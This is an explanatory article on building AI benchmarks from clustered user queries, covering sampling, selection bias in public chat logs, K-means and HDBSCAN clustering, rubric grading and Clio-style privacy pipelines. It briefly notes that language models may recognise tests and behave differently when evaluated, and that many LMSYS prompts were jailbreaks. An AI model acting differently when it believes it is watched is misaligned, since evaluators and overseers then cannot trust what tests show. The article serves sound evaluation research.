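# Building AI benchmarks from clustered user queries: method, quality control and representativeness

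## What is a benchmark built from user queries, and what is it meant to measure?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. Researchers give the tasks to several systems and average each system's grades into a score, usually a percentage, which they use to compare systems and follow progress over time. Many readers also take the score as a forecast of how well a system will serve its users.

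Some benchmarks take their tasks from exams. RACE, from 2017, consists of multiple-choice questions from English tests for Chinese students. Other benchmarks use questions written by paid workers. A third source is the query log, the stored record of what users typed into a deployed system such as a search engine, a chatbot or a company's help desk. For example, the log of Microsoft's search engine Bing includes the query "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada" (OSAP is Ontario's student aid program).

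Much of the appeal of user queries is that they differ from questions written for an exam. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *MS MARCO*, pointed out that in most question-answering datasets of the time, crowd workers made up questions about a text they had in front of them. People using a search engine do not have the answer yet, make typing errors, and may write "barack obama age" instead of a full question. Workers who have just read the answer also tend to reuse its wording. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, noted this about SQuAD, a popular dataset of questions on Wikipedia articles, and added that distracting sentences easily fooled the systems trained on it. A query log also records how often people make each kind of request, which an exam author can only guess.

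A newer reason to use real queries is that language models have become good at recognizing tests and may behave differently when they do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real user conversations as tests. It gave the same label to 5.1% of logged conversations that the company replayed with a new final reply, and to almost 100% of conversations in conventional test sets, which consist mostly of artificial examples.

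A raw log of user queries has no reference answers, and it contains names, private details, duplicates and messages that a stranger couldn't understand. Most of the work of building a benchmark from such a log goes into dealing with these problems.

### One query, from log to graded item

Suppose a firm sells invoicing software to small businesses and wants to know which language model should answer its customers' questions. It could use a six-step procedure similar to the one that *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) applied to support requests at Wix, a website-building company.

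1. Collect. The builders want a score that describes all the questions customers will bring to the help desk. Those customers and their questions are the target population. What the builders actually have is 40,000 chat messages from March to May, and these form the sampling frame, the set of queries from which test items can come. A customer who telephoned belongs to the target population but not to the sampling frame. Among the 40,000 messages is this one: "hi its dana from corner bakery, switched banks but invoices still show old acct, 3 already sent!!"

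2. Clean. Software removes Dana's name and the bakery's. It also drops duplicates, spam and messages that only ask for a human agent. At the AI search company Perplexity, which built the benchmark *DRACO* (2026) from its own users' requests, a language model did the cleaning, so that no analyst ever read a raw query.

3. Cluster. A program converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. "Wrong IBAN on my invoice" ends up near Dana's message although the two have hardly a word in common. An algorithm then puts messages with close embeddings into one group, a cluster. Dana's cluster has 900 messages. Someone reads a few dozen of them and names the group "changing payment details", which makes it a task category. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, did this with 10,456,576 requests to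 personal AI assistants, and had a language model check whether the largest clusters held together.

4. Select. The builders decide how many places each category gets, and which messages fill them. If a benchmark of 200 items is to mirror the log, 900 messages out of 40,000 earn four or five places. If the builders want only difficult cases, the category might get ten places or none.

5. Rewrite. An editor turns Dana's message into something a stranger can answer: "I switched banks, but my invoices still show the old account number. Three invoices have already gone out. How do I fix this?" With the material needed to grade a response, this becomes a test item, one question or task in the finished benchmark. A help-desk item also needs a frozen copy of the help pages, since the right answer changes whenever the product does. Cohen and colleagues published a snapshot of 6,221 Wix articles along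 with their questions.

6. Write and check answers. A support expert writes the reference answer, against which graders will compare a model's answer: change the number under payment settings; invoices already sent keep the old number, so cancel those three and issue them again. A colleague tries this in a test account and notices a gap. The three customers may pay into the old account in the meantime, so Dana should warn them. The expert adds the warning.

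Graders could now hold each model's reply against the reference answer and form an overall impression. Many recent projects have the experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that graders judge separately. The grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that reads another model's reply and returns a verdict on each criterion. For one reply to Dana's question, the verdicts might look like this:

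| What the reply must contain | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Where to change the account number | 1.0 | pass |
| That invoices already sent keep the old number | 0.8 | pass |
| The advice to cancel and reissue the three invoices | 0.8 | fail |
| The advice to warn the three customers | 0.4 | pass |

Benchmarks differ in how they turn these verdicts into a score. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research tasks from everyday life and work, divides the weight of the criteria passed by the total weight, so the reply would get 2.2 / 3.0, or 73%. The benchmark score is the plain average over all items. *LifeSearch* calls each criterion a "rubric", so its 4,014 rubrics come to about 20 per task. In ShellBench a task counts as passed only if every criterion is met, so the same reply would get zero. *DRACO* adds criteria with negative weights for things a reply should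 not contain, down to −500 for dangerous medical recommendations. A score of 60% on one of these benchmarks is therefore not equivalent to 60% on another, even apart from differences in where their queries came from.

### From search logs to company traffic

The two best-known forerunners of these benchmarks were built from search engine query logs, which existed long before chatbot logs. For MS MARCO, Microsoft's researchers sampled queries from Bing and used a classifier to remove those that were not questions. Bing then retrieved about ten passages for each question, and human editors wrote an answer using only those passages or marked the question as unanswerable. The dataset first appeared in 2016 and later grew to 1,010,916 questions.

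Natural Questions did the same for Google in 2019, with a narrower task. An annotator saw a question and one Wikipedia page, and marked the paragraph or table that contained the answer, plus a short answer if there was one. About 50 annotators did this, taking an average of 80 seconds per question. They judged 14% of the questions to be bad (for example, ambiguous or asking for an opinion) and found no answer on the page for another 37%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept all of these in the dataset because they considered deciding whether to answer to be part of the task.

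Natural Questions drew its items from Google queries that had passed several filters. A query had to be at least eight words long, because the researchers wanted a harder test of language understanding, and several users had to have issued it within a short period. It also had to match one of five grammatical patterns, which kept most real questions but dropped many that begin with "how to". Finally, a Wikipedia page had to appear among Google's top five results. The dataset is a good collection of real questions, but it's far from a random sample of what people ask Google.

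Search logs also contain few of the requests people began making once chatbots were in wide use, such as correcting essays, repairing code and drafting emails. Two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M in 2023 and WildChat in 2024, each gave outside researchers about a million chatbot conversations. WildBench took its test items from this kind of log. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, a program that automatically selects demanding prompts from such logs.

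Since 2025 companies have increasingly built benchmarks from their own traffic. WixQA includes 200 real customer questions with answers written by Wix's support experts. DRACO has 100 tasks that began as requests to Perplexity's "deep research" product, which searches the web at length and writes a report. ShellBench, from November 2026, also has 100 tasks, but they are less directly tied to user queries. A language model wrote a short description of each cluster of queries, and developers built the tasks from these descriptions rather than from individual users' messages.

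The phrase "real user queries" can even cover requests written by hired crowd workers, who wrote the seeds for the tasks that Wang and colleagues describe as "derived from real-user query seeds". Such requests may well be realistic, but they are drawn from whatever the workers thought of, so they provide no information about how often anyone makes them.

### Three things a score can estimate

The builders at the invoicing firm have 200 places to fill in their benchmark. How they should fill them depends on what they want the score to estimate, and there are at least three possibilities.

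A benchmark built from user queries may be meant to measure average performance over all requests. If each possible request q makes up a share p(q) of real traffic and the model scores s(q) on it, average performance is the sum of p(q) × s(q) over all requests. The natural way to estimate it is to draw requests at random from the log and take the mean score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, contains a forecast of this type. OpenAI sampled uniformly from the ChatGPT conversations of users who allow such use, excluded conversations with images or audio, had the new model replace the last reply with its own, and counted the new replies that broke OpenAI's rules. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy.

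Random sampling is a poor way to study rare or difficult cases because it finds so few of them. OpenAI puts the limit of its own method at behaviors that occur about once in 200,000 messages. Builders who want to measure performance on hard requests therefore select them deliberately. For a separate test set in the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI used conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The same warning appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *DRACO* started from 1,000 requests that had followed a thumbs-down or other sign of an unhappy user. Its builders then chose 100 tasks so that the shares of finance, law, shopping and other subjects matched Perplexity's usage. The mix of subjects is therefore close to real use, but the tasks are much harder.

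Other builders mainly want a ranking of models. Items that every model passes or every model fails are useless for this. The benchmark needs high separability, meaning the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap, and it needs to agree with some outside standard, such as which replies people prefer. Random samples can also do badly here. Li and colleagues found that 250 hard prompts from WildChat produced a ranking much closer to that of human voters than 250 random ones did.

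A sample that suits one of these purposes can mislead on another. Suppose 90% of the invoicing firm's requests are routine and 10% are hard, and two models perform as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Routine requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 94.2% |
| Model B | 90% | 75% | 88.5% |

On a benchmark of 200 hard items, B would lead by about 15 points. That result would be correct for hard requests, but a firm that switched to B because of it would give its customers worse answers on average. On a benchmark of 200 random items, A would most likely lead. Only about 20 of those items would be hard, though, so each would move the hard-request score by five points, and noise could easily hide B's advantage on hard requests.

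Neither sample is enough to decide which model the firm should pick. If customers can solve most routine problems using the help pages, and the hard cases are the ones where money goes to the wrong bank account, B might be the better choice despite its lower average.

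## Whose queries are in the logs, and whose are missing?

The invoicing firm's 40,000 messages come from customers who had an account, noticed the chat window and preferred typing to calling. For any log, how people reach the service largely determines who and what is in the sampling frame. A benchmark built from that frame reflects this mix of people and requests, however carefully its builders clean, group and grade the queries.

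### How people get into each log

The million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from websites for trying out language models. These were a demo of the open chatbot Vicuna and Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*). The conversations involve 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses.

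Visitors to such sites often don't need the answer. Someone may ask a riddle she already knows the solution to, to see which model gets it right. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) say that LMSYS users come to evaluate models, and that their conversations are shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. They also scored samples of prompts from both collections for quality, and WildChat's scored higher. When they read LMSYS prompts from users who had praised the model, they found that many were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and that the praise was meant to encourage the model.

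This description fits Chatbot Arena better than it fits the whole collection, which also includes ordinary chats with a single model. But Kireyev (2026), who worked with those chats in *RAW*, also warns that users of both LMSYS and WildChat "skew toward enthusiasts and testers".

The published LMSYS files contain no timestamps or user identifiers. If a prompt appears in 300 slightly different versions, an outsider can't tell whether 300 people wrote them or one person did. Benchmark builders therefore can't limit each user to one query, or check whether requests changed as the models improved. Kireyev needed to know which conversations came from the same person to calculate margins of error, and had to use groups of near-identical prompts as a substitute.

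WildChat's conversations come from two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, put them on Hugging Face, where developers share machine learning models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice, in pop-up windows, that the institute could publish their conversations. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024, and a larger one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Because people mostly came with everyday tasks, Liu and colleagues consider WildChat closer to real needs than LMSYS.

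It is less clear who accepted the offer. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) suggest in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that they may have included technical people who already knew Hugging Face, people who could not afford ChatGPT or lived in a country that bans it, and people who wanted to push the model toward explicit or prohibited content. Researchers can only guess how large these groups are. The metadata that Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) list in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* include the time, language, country, state and a hashed (scrambled) IP address, but not age, sex, education or occupation.

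ShellBench's ten million requests came from personal assistant users who had opted in to sharing them. A lawyer with client files on her computer would probably decline, and so might anyone who uses an assistant for medical or financial matters. The researchers don't have the requests of people who declined, so it is hard to establish how much they differ from the ones that were shared.

Companies that sample their own traffic can reach many more ordinary users, but they exclude people too, as OpenAI did in its forecast for GPT-5.6. Martinez (2026), in *Measuring GEO Visibility*, similarly points out that the analysis of consumer use in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, does not cover every account, message and product. A firm that wanted to know how well a model handles work done under business contracts would need a different sample.

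### A few people with a great many conversations

The best evidence on WildChat's skew comes from Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who compared it with conversations from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search engine chatbot. A language model labeled each conversation by subject and by what the user was trying to do. The researchers also grouped users by how many days they were active, with 1 to 10 days as low activity, 11 to 25 as middle, and 26 or more as high. For Copilot, they sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, because a simple random sample would have contained too few heavy users.

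| Share of conversations | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users show the same tendencies as Copilot's high-activity users, but more strongly. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the full range of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from low-activity Copilot users and 0.19 from high-activity ones. When they compared users' purposes, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26. Simple fact lookups made up 62% of Copilot conversations at the start of the period studied, and 32% of WildChat's.

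Copilot is an imperfect baseline. Its place in a search engine probably explains some of the fact-finding, and the sample covers only the English-language interface in 2024. The comparison measures how much the two platforms differ, not how far either is from the average AI user. Still, a benchmark builder who used WildChat to represent casual chatbot users would include about six times as much creative writing as casual Copilot users ask for.

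The skew remained even after a filter that should have reduced it. Hicke and Tomlinson treated each hashed IP address as one user and discarded addresses with more than 161 conversations or more than three countries, states or languages, assuming these were shared networks. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Some of those addresses may each have belonged to one heavy user. The method can also count one person several times, since someone who chats at home, in a café and at the library appears as three users.

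Gupta and colleagues found that a few heavy users can change the overall mix of queries. They classified 34% of the 573,453 English conversations in the first release as requests for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. One user asked more than 30 times for versions of a time-travel story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington. About 2% of the users who requested fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the dataset fell to 7.1%.

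Both percentages are correct. If the target population is requests, as in the average defined earlier, fiction makes up a third of it. If it is people, because the builders want a score that reflects a typical user's experience, 7.1% is closer to the right share. Builders can choose between the two, at least roughly, with WildChat but not with LMSYS, which lacks the identifiers.

WildChat also changes late in the collection period. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations and addresses, which they traced to masses of prompts with identical templates for jobs such as translation and picking names out of text. People had apparently connected programs to the free chatbots to avoid paying for access through a programming interface (API). Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onward but kept earlier templated prompts, after checking that removing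 them made little difference to the trends.

Those spikes matter for anyone who uses the full dataset. Ma and colleagues analyzed 37,845 Australian conversations up to July 2025 and found that translation was the most frequent category. This may well reflect what people there need, since Australia has many migrants and international students, but some of the translation requests could have come from programs.

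### Why human origin is not enough

Most WildChat prompts come from people who want something done. Martinez, who writes about how companies measure their websites' visibility in AI-generated answers, argues that this doesn't make the prompts representative. Logs from a help desk, a company's internal search and a general chatbot can all contain genuine questions, but the users and their aims differ. A builder has to ask whether the way a log was produced supports the specific claim the benchmark will be used to make.

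Statisticians can often correct for uneven collection by giving each logged request the weight 1/π(x), where π(x) is the probability that a request of type x ends up in the log. At the invoicing firm, a question about late payments might have a one-in-four chance of being logged, because most customers phone about money, while a question about adding a logo has a one-in-two chance. Counting each late-payment message twice as heavily as each logo message then restores the true proportions.

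This works only if π(x) is greater than zero for every type of request in the target population. This requirement is called the overlap condition, or positivity. If π(x) is zero for some type, the logs contain no messages of that type to weight. For example, if the firm's chat window opens only after a customer has logged in, "I'm locked out of my account" will never appear in the chat log, however long the firm collects messages.

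Queries can be missing from the log even when the overlap condition holds. Questions about year-end reports may not appear in messages written between March and May, but the firm would find them if it also collected in December. Martinez distinguishes such gaps from failures of overlap and adds that reweighting the existing data can't fill either kind. For example, reweighting English requests won't show how a model handles other languages unless we assume that its performance in English is related to its performance in those languages.

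Collecting more messages from the same chat window doesn't solve the problem either, as Martinez notes, citing a 2018 paper by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. A larger sample reduces random sampling error but not the error from leaving out locked-out customers. With 400,000 messages instead of 40,000, the firm would get a more precise estimate for the customers who reach the chat window, but would know no more about the rest.

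### People who never came and requests that people gave up on

People who have never used a platform are missing from its log. Some join later, and their first conversations give an idea of what the earlier log lacked. Between April and September 2024, the share of Copilot conversations in which users asked for a piece of writing rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, while simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. The number of messages per conversation grew by about half, and so did the length of users' sentences, which Hicke and Tomlinson took as a rough measure of complexity.

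Most of the shift came from new users, who behaved differently from the start, rather than from people learning to use the chatbot. Individual users barely changed, and their sentences became only 6–10% longer over the months that the researchers followed them. A benchmark built from April's log would therefore have underrepresented the requests that were common by September. The newcomers also made more complex requests than the early users had, although one might expect late adopters to make simpler ones. People who still don't use chatbots could differ in yet another way, and only surveys can reach them.

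Users may stop asking a chatbot about one topic but keep using it for others. Suppose the invoicing firm's chatbot gave bad answers about sales tax last year, and customers learned to ask their accountants instead. This year's log has hardly any tax questions, so the benchmark has none. The firm concludes that its customers don't care about tax, and a new model that handles tax well scores no higher for it.

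Some evidence suggests that bad responses drive users away, at least in the short term. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse one user's request and comply with a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev used this randomness as a natural experiment, comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after compliance. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal clearly lowered the chance of another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

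These figures cover people who dropped a conversation, and they may well have come back the next day with the same question. Kireyev also cites an analysis by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues (2020) of a bank's chatbot over a longer period, which found that 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single exchange in which the chatbot failed to make progress.

Failure can also fill a log with repeated versions of the same request. In the sample of risky prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated the refused request or made it more extreme. A builder who samples from such a log at random will draw too many requests from a few stubborn users.

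Requests for help in getting to a website may be disappearing from Copilot's logs. They fell from 5.3% of conversations to 1.7% within six months, and the more active users made fewer of them over time. In WildChat, such requests had the lowest completion rate of the nine purposes that Hicke and Tomlinson distinguished, at 62% among low-activity users. Copilot users may have found that the chatbot was bad at this and stopped asking, or they may have gone back to the nearby search box.

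These questions are hard to settle from a log, because logs are a poor record of failure. When two people judged whether users had completed their tasks, they agreed on only 62% of the sampled conversations. Many of the conversations that a language model had labeled incomplete contained no real task, only a message like "Hi."

Early experiences may also affect how people word the requests they do make. Zhu and colleagues studied the opening prompts of 139,535 WildChat sessions by 7,955 users. People kept bringing new kinds of tasks, about two for every three sessions, but within roughly five sessions they settled on two to four ways of phrasing them. Those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later prompts, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

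The researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for some users being more polite than others. Early use still strongly predicted later use, although they acknowledge that their data can't establish cause and effect. Each user settled into their own habits, and users did not become more similar to one another over time.

The number of users in a log therefore matters at least as much to a benchmark builder as the number of queries. Ten thousand prompts from a hundred people contain only a few hundred ways of asking. The age of the log matters too. WildChat's first users formed their habits on GPT-3.5, and Zhu and colleagues found that people began to vary their phrasing again when they switched to GPT-4. Someone whose first chatbot was a 2026 model may write quite different prompts.

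### Queries written by software

It used to be reasonable to assume that a person had typed a search query, apart from some bot traffic. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) describes how this is changing. A person's request still usually starts the process, but a language model then breaks it up and sends several queries to the search engine. Dana's message about her old account number might become "change bank account on invoice template" and "how to correct invoice already sent", without her typing errors or any sign that she was in a hurry.

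*Q2D-Web* (Bykov, 2026) is a benchmark for testing retrievers, the parts of a search system that fetch candidate documents. It contains 190 million web documents and 70,000 search queries in ten languages. AI agents wrote the queries from real users' questions and the conversations around them. Bykov used agents' queries because they differ from human searches and are what a retriever receives when agents do the searching. The choice makes sense for this purpose because the agents are the retriever's users, so their queries are the benchmark's target population.

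The same queries would be a misleading record of what people want. A request for a market report might set off dozens of searches, while "make this email friendlier" sets off none. Counting searches would make it look as if nearly everyone was doing research. To describe people's needs, a builder has to count the requests behind the searches, which is possible only if the log links each search to the conversation that prompted it.

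The mix of queries affected the results. Bykov scored 13 retrievers using three sets of relevance judgments and found that their ranking barely depended on which set was used, but differed substantially between subjects, languages and types of query. Visitors to Perplexity's *Q2D-Web Leaderboard* can break the results down by language and other categories, so a company with customers in one country can look up the scores for its own language instead of relying on an average over ten languages.

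### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Perplexity can verify that the mix of subjects in *DRACO* matches the company's usage, because the requests are private. The study that found WildChat unusual has the same weakness. Microsoft can't release the Copilot conversations, so other researchers can repeat only the WildChat half of the comparison, for which Hicke and Tomlinson published their code and labels. They also report some Copilot figures only in relative terms. For example, they report that conversations became longer by about half, but not how long they were originally.

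Gupta and colleagues classified 10% of WildChat's English conversations as explicit, but observed that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content. The companies may have counted such conversations under a broader heading like content creation. They may also have far fewer of them, since a free chatbot that requires no account, like WildChat's, is an obvious choice for explicit conversations. Because the companies' logs are private, outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

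Companies also have a good reason to keep their logs closed. The WildChat team ran software to remove names, email addresses and other personal details before publishing, but later researchers still found sensitive information in the conversations, and the team took further steps to remove it. WildChat's users had agreed to publication, but a help desk that published its customers' messages would be taking the same risk with people who had only asked for help.

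A company can describe a log without releasing it. It could publish the dates the log covers, the number of users and queries, the groups it excluded, and its estimate of how much of the traffic came from software. Outsiders would have to trust these figures, but they could compare them with surveys and public logs. Microsoft's researchers did part of this for Copilot, and reported only figures that combined data from more than 200 users.

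## How are queries grouped into task categories, and can the groups be trusted?

The invoicing firm needs to know how many of its 40,000 messages deal with late payments before it can decide how many test items should. Sorting them by hand, at ten seconds each, would take one employee about 111 hours. At that rate, sorting the ten million requests behind ShellBench would take one person more than 14 years of full-time work. Benchmark builders therefore leave most of the sorting to software. Some run a clustering algorithm on the log, while others write a list of categories first and have a language model assign each message to one.

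### From messages to positions

Clustering usually starts with removing duplicates. Li and colleagues took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn, and everything not in English. Removing duplicates prevents a script that sends the same prompt thousands of times from producing a huge cluster, but it also erases information about demand. If 300 customers ask how to add a logo, a firm can keep one copy for clustering but should record that it was asked 300 times.

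An embedding model then turns each remaining message into a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. BenchBuilder uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers per text. Developers train such models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, so how close two messages are reflects whatever kinds of similarity those pairs had, and no single number represents the task the user wants done.

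With so many coordinates, most pairs of texts are about equally far apart, which makes it hard to tell crowded areas from empty ones. Some builders therefore reduce the number of dimensions before clustering, often with UMAP. UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbors in a network, then arranges the texts in a space with only a few dimensions so that linked texts sit close together. This mostly preserves neighborhoods, but it often distorts the distances between far-apart groups and the density within a group. The procedure is also partly random, so a second run can produce a different map.

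### K-means on six messages

The most widely used clustering algorithm is K-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, K, and the algorithm looks for K centers that lie as close as possible to the messages around them. More exactly, it tries to minimize

J = Σ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where xᵢ is the position of message i, μ(i) is the center of the cluster that contains it, and ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖² is the squared distance between the two. Comparing all possible groupings would take far too long for a real log, so the usual procedure starts with a guess, often K messages picked at random as centers, and alternates two steps:

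1. Assign every message to its nearest center.
2. Move each center to the average position of the messages assigned to it.

It stops when a round changes nothing. Here are six messages to the invoicing firm, with invented positions in two dimensions:

| | Message | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "switched banks but invoices still show old acct" | (1, 1) |
| 2 | "customer paid into my old account, what now" | (4, 1) |
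| 3 | "wrong IBAN on my invoice" | (1, 4) |
| 4 | "how do I send a reminder for an unpaid invoice" | (6, 6) |
| 5 | "invoice 60 days late, can I add a fee" | (8, 6) |
| 6 | "client says he paid but it still shows overdue" | (7, 3) |

Suppose K is 2 and the centers start at messages 1 and 2. Message 3 is closer to message 1 (squared distance 9) than to message 2 (squared distance 18). Messages 4, 5 and 6 are closer to message 2. The clusters are therefore {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5, 6}, and J is 92.

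The centers now move to the averages of their clusters, (1, 2.5) and (6.25, 4), and J drops to 31.25. In the next round, message 2 is closer to the center at (1, 2.5), with a squared distance of 11.25 against 14.06, so it changes clusters. The centers move to (2, 2) and (7, 5), and J falls to 20. Another round changes nothing, leaving three messages about bank accounts in one cluster and three about unpaid invoices in the other.

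Neither step can increase J. Assigning a message to a nearer center shrinks its term in the sum, and the average of a group's messages is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. There are only finitely many ways to group six messages, so the procedure must stop, though it may not stop at the best grouping.

The firm can't use J to decide how many categories its customers' messages fall into, because adding clusters lowers J. It is 71 with one cluster, 20 with two, 12.5 with the best three, and zero with six, when every message is its own center. Some builders plot J against the number of clusters, K, and choose the K where the curve bends, which here would be two. Others choose K according to how specific they want their categories to be.

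### Leaving some messages out

K-means assigns every message to a cluster, even one that is far from all the others. Suppose a seventh message, "do you hire students in the summer", lies at (2, 9), far from the rest. Its squared distance is 41 from the center of the unpaid-invoice cluster and 49 from the other center, so k-means adds it to the unpaid invoices, which moves their center from (7, 5) to (5.75, 6).

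Density-based algorithms treat a cluster as a crowded area with emptier space around it. A simple version links any two messages less than 3.5 apart and calls every linked group of at least three a cluster. Message 1 is 3 away from messages 2 and 3, so those three form a cluster. Messages 4, 5 and 6 are between 2 and 3.2 apart and form another. The gap between the two clusters, from message 2 to message 6, is 3.6, so they stay separate. The job inquiry is 5 away from its nearest neighbor and stays unassigned.

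With a cutoff of 4 instead of 3.5, all six messages about invoices would merge into one cluster. HDBSCAN doesn't need a single cutoff. It first stretches the distances around messages in sparse areas, so that a few stray messages can't connect two crowded areas. Then, in effect, it gradually lowers the cutoff from a large value and records how groups split, ignoring splinters below a minimum size that the user sets. It keeps the groups that persist longest as the cutoff tightens and labels messages outside these groups "noise".

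BenchBuilder uses HDBSCAN after UMAP. It divided the Chatbot Arena prompts into 4,000 topics, with at most 50 prompts per topic on average. HDBSCAN leaves out prompts it labels as noise, which makes the clusters cleaner and easier to name. However, rare and oddly worded requests are the most likely to be left out, and together they can make up a large share of a chat log. A benchmark that draws items only from clusters covers none of these requests, so it would help readers if builders reported how many there were.

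### Naming and merging

To turn a cluster into a category, builders usually give a language model a sample of its messages and ask for a title and a short description. A model given 20 messages from a cluster of 900 can easily miss a kind of request that makes up 5% of the cluster.

Since K-means does not indicate when K is too large, builders often choose a large K and merge clusters afterward. The firm might find one cluster called "late fees" and another called "charging interest on overdue invoices". A language model can read all the titles and propose which clusters to combine, but without the messages it can miss differences that the titles don't mention. For example, it might merge a cluster that contains questions about what the law allows with one that contains questions about which button to press.

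### ShellBench's 233 clusters

For ShellBench, Koc and colleagues embedded each request with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and clustered the embeddings with K-means. They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether each of the 250 largest clusters was coherent, based on 100 requests from each, and it accepted 233. For each accepted cluster, GPT-6.1 Sol then wrote the scenario description used to create its tasks.

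The coherence check covered 25,000 requests, or about 0.24% of the log. That's enough to detect a badly mixed cluster, since if a fifth of a cluster's requests don't belong, about 20 of the 100 sampled from it will be misplaced. But if only 1% of the requests are of a different kind, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of them.

A benchmark builder also needs more than coherent clusters. All 233 clusters could be coherent even if five of them described the same task in different words. The coherence check also can't detect a common need that K-means has split into clusters too small to reach the top 250.

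Koc and colleagues don't report what share of the requests the 233 clusters cover, and they say that privacy concerns prevent them from releasing aggregate statistics. If there are K clusters in total, the 250 largest must contain at least 250/K of all requests, because their average size is at least the average for all clusters. That minimum is 25% if K is 1,000 and 2.5% if K is 10,000. The real share is probably higher, because cluster sizes in chat logs tend to be very uneven.

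Rejecting 17 clusters reduces the share further, possibly by a lot, because clusters sometimes grow large by collecting leftover queries. The final benchmark has 100 tasks, so at least 133 of the 233 scenarios have no task of their own.

Many users almost certainly make requests like those in each of the 233 clusters, but readers can't tell from the paper whether ShellBench tests most of what people want from a personal assistant or a small part of it.

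### Clustering summaries instead of messages

A company that doesn't want its employees to read conversations can have a model summarize them first. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistant, built for this purpose. Clio works as follows:

1. A model extracts what the researchers call facets from each conversation. Some are simple, such as the language or the number of turns. Others are short written answers to a question, such as what task the user wants the assistant to perform. The instructions tell the model to omit private information.
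2. An embedding model converts these answers into positions, and K-means groups them, sometimes into many thousands of clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few user accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details. Another check removes any cluster whose summary still contains some.
5. K-means and a language model together arrange the clusters into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

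Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 to extract the facets.

Because the summaries are free text, the researchers could not formally guarantee privacy, so they applied several imperfect safeguards in sequence. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no cluster that reached the analysts contained private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting private information from this kind of output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size.

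If the invoicing firm set a minimum cluster size of 50, a type of request that 30 customers make each quarter would disappear or end up in a larger, vaguer cluster. Tamkin and colleagues list this loss of detail as a limitation and say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior.

### How well Clio did in tests

Anthropic's reviewers checked each stage of the pipeline by hand. They read 200 conversations along with their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Accuracy was 93% for the 100 conversations picked at random and 98% for the 100 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some requests.

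Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters built from random conversations and 96% of those built from flagged conversations. At the higher levels of the hierarchy, 97% of the titles were accurate.

These are good results, but the reviewers were judging a grouping that already existed. They did notice that a conversation about a stock was wrongly placed in a cluster called "analyze business case studies". But it's easier to accept a plausible label than to come up with the same label independently. The review also can't show whether a different set of clusters would have fitted the conversations just as well.

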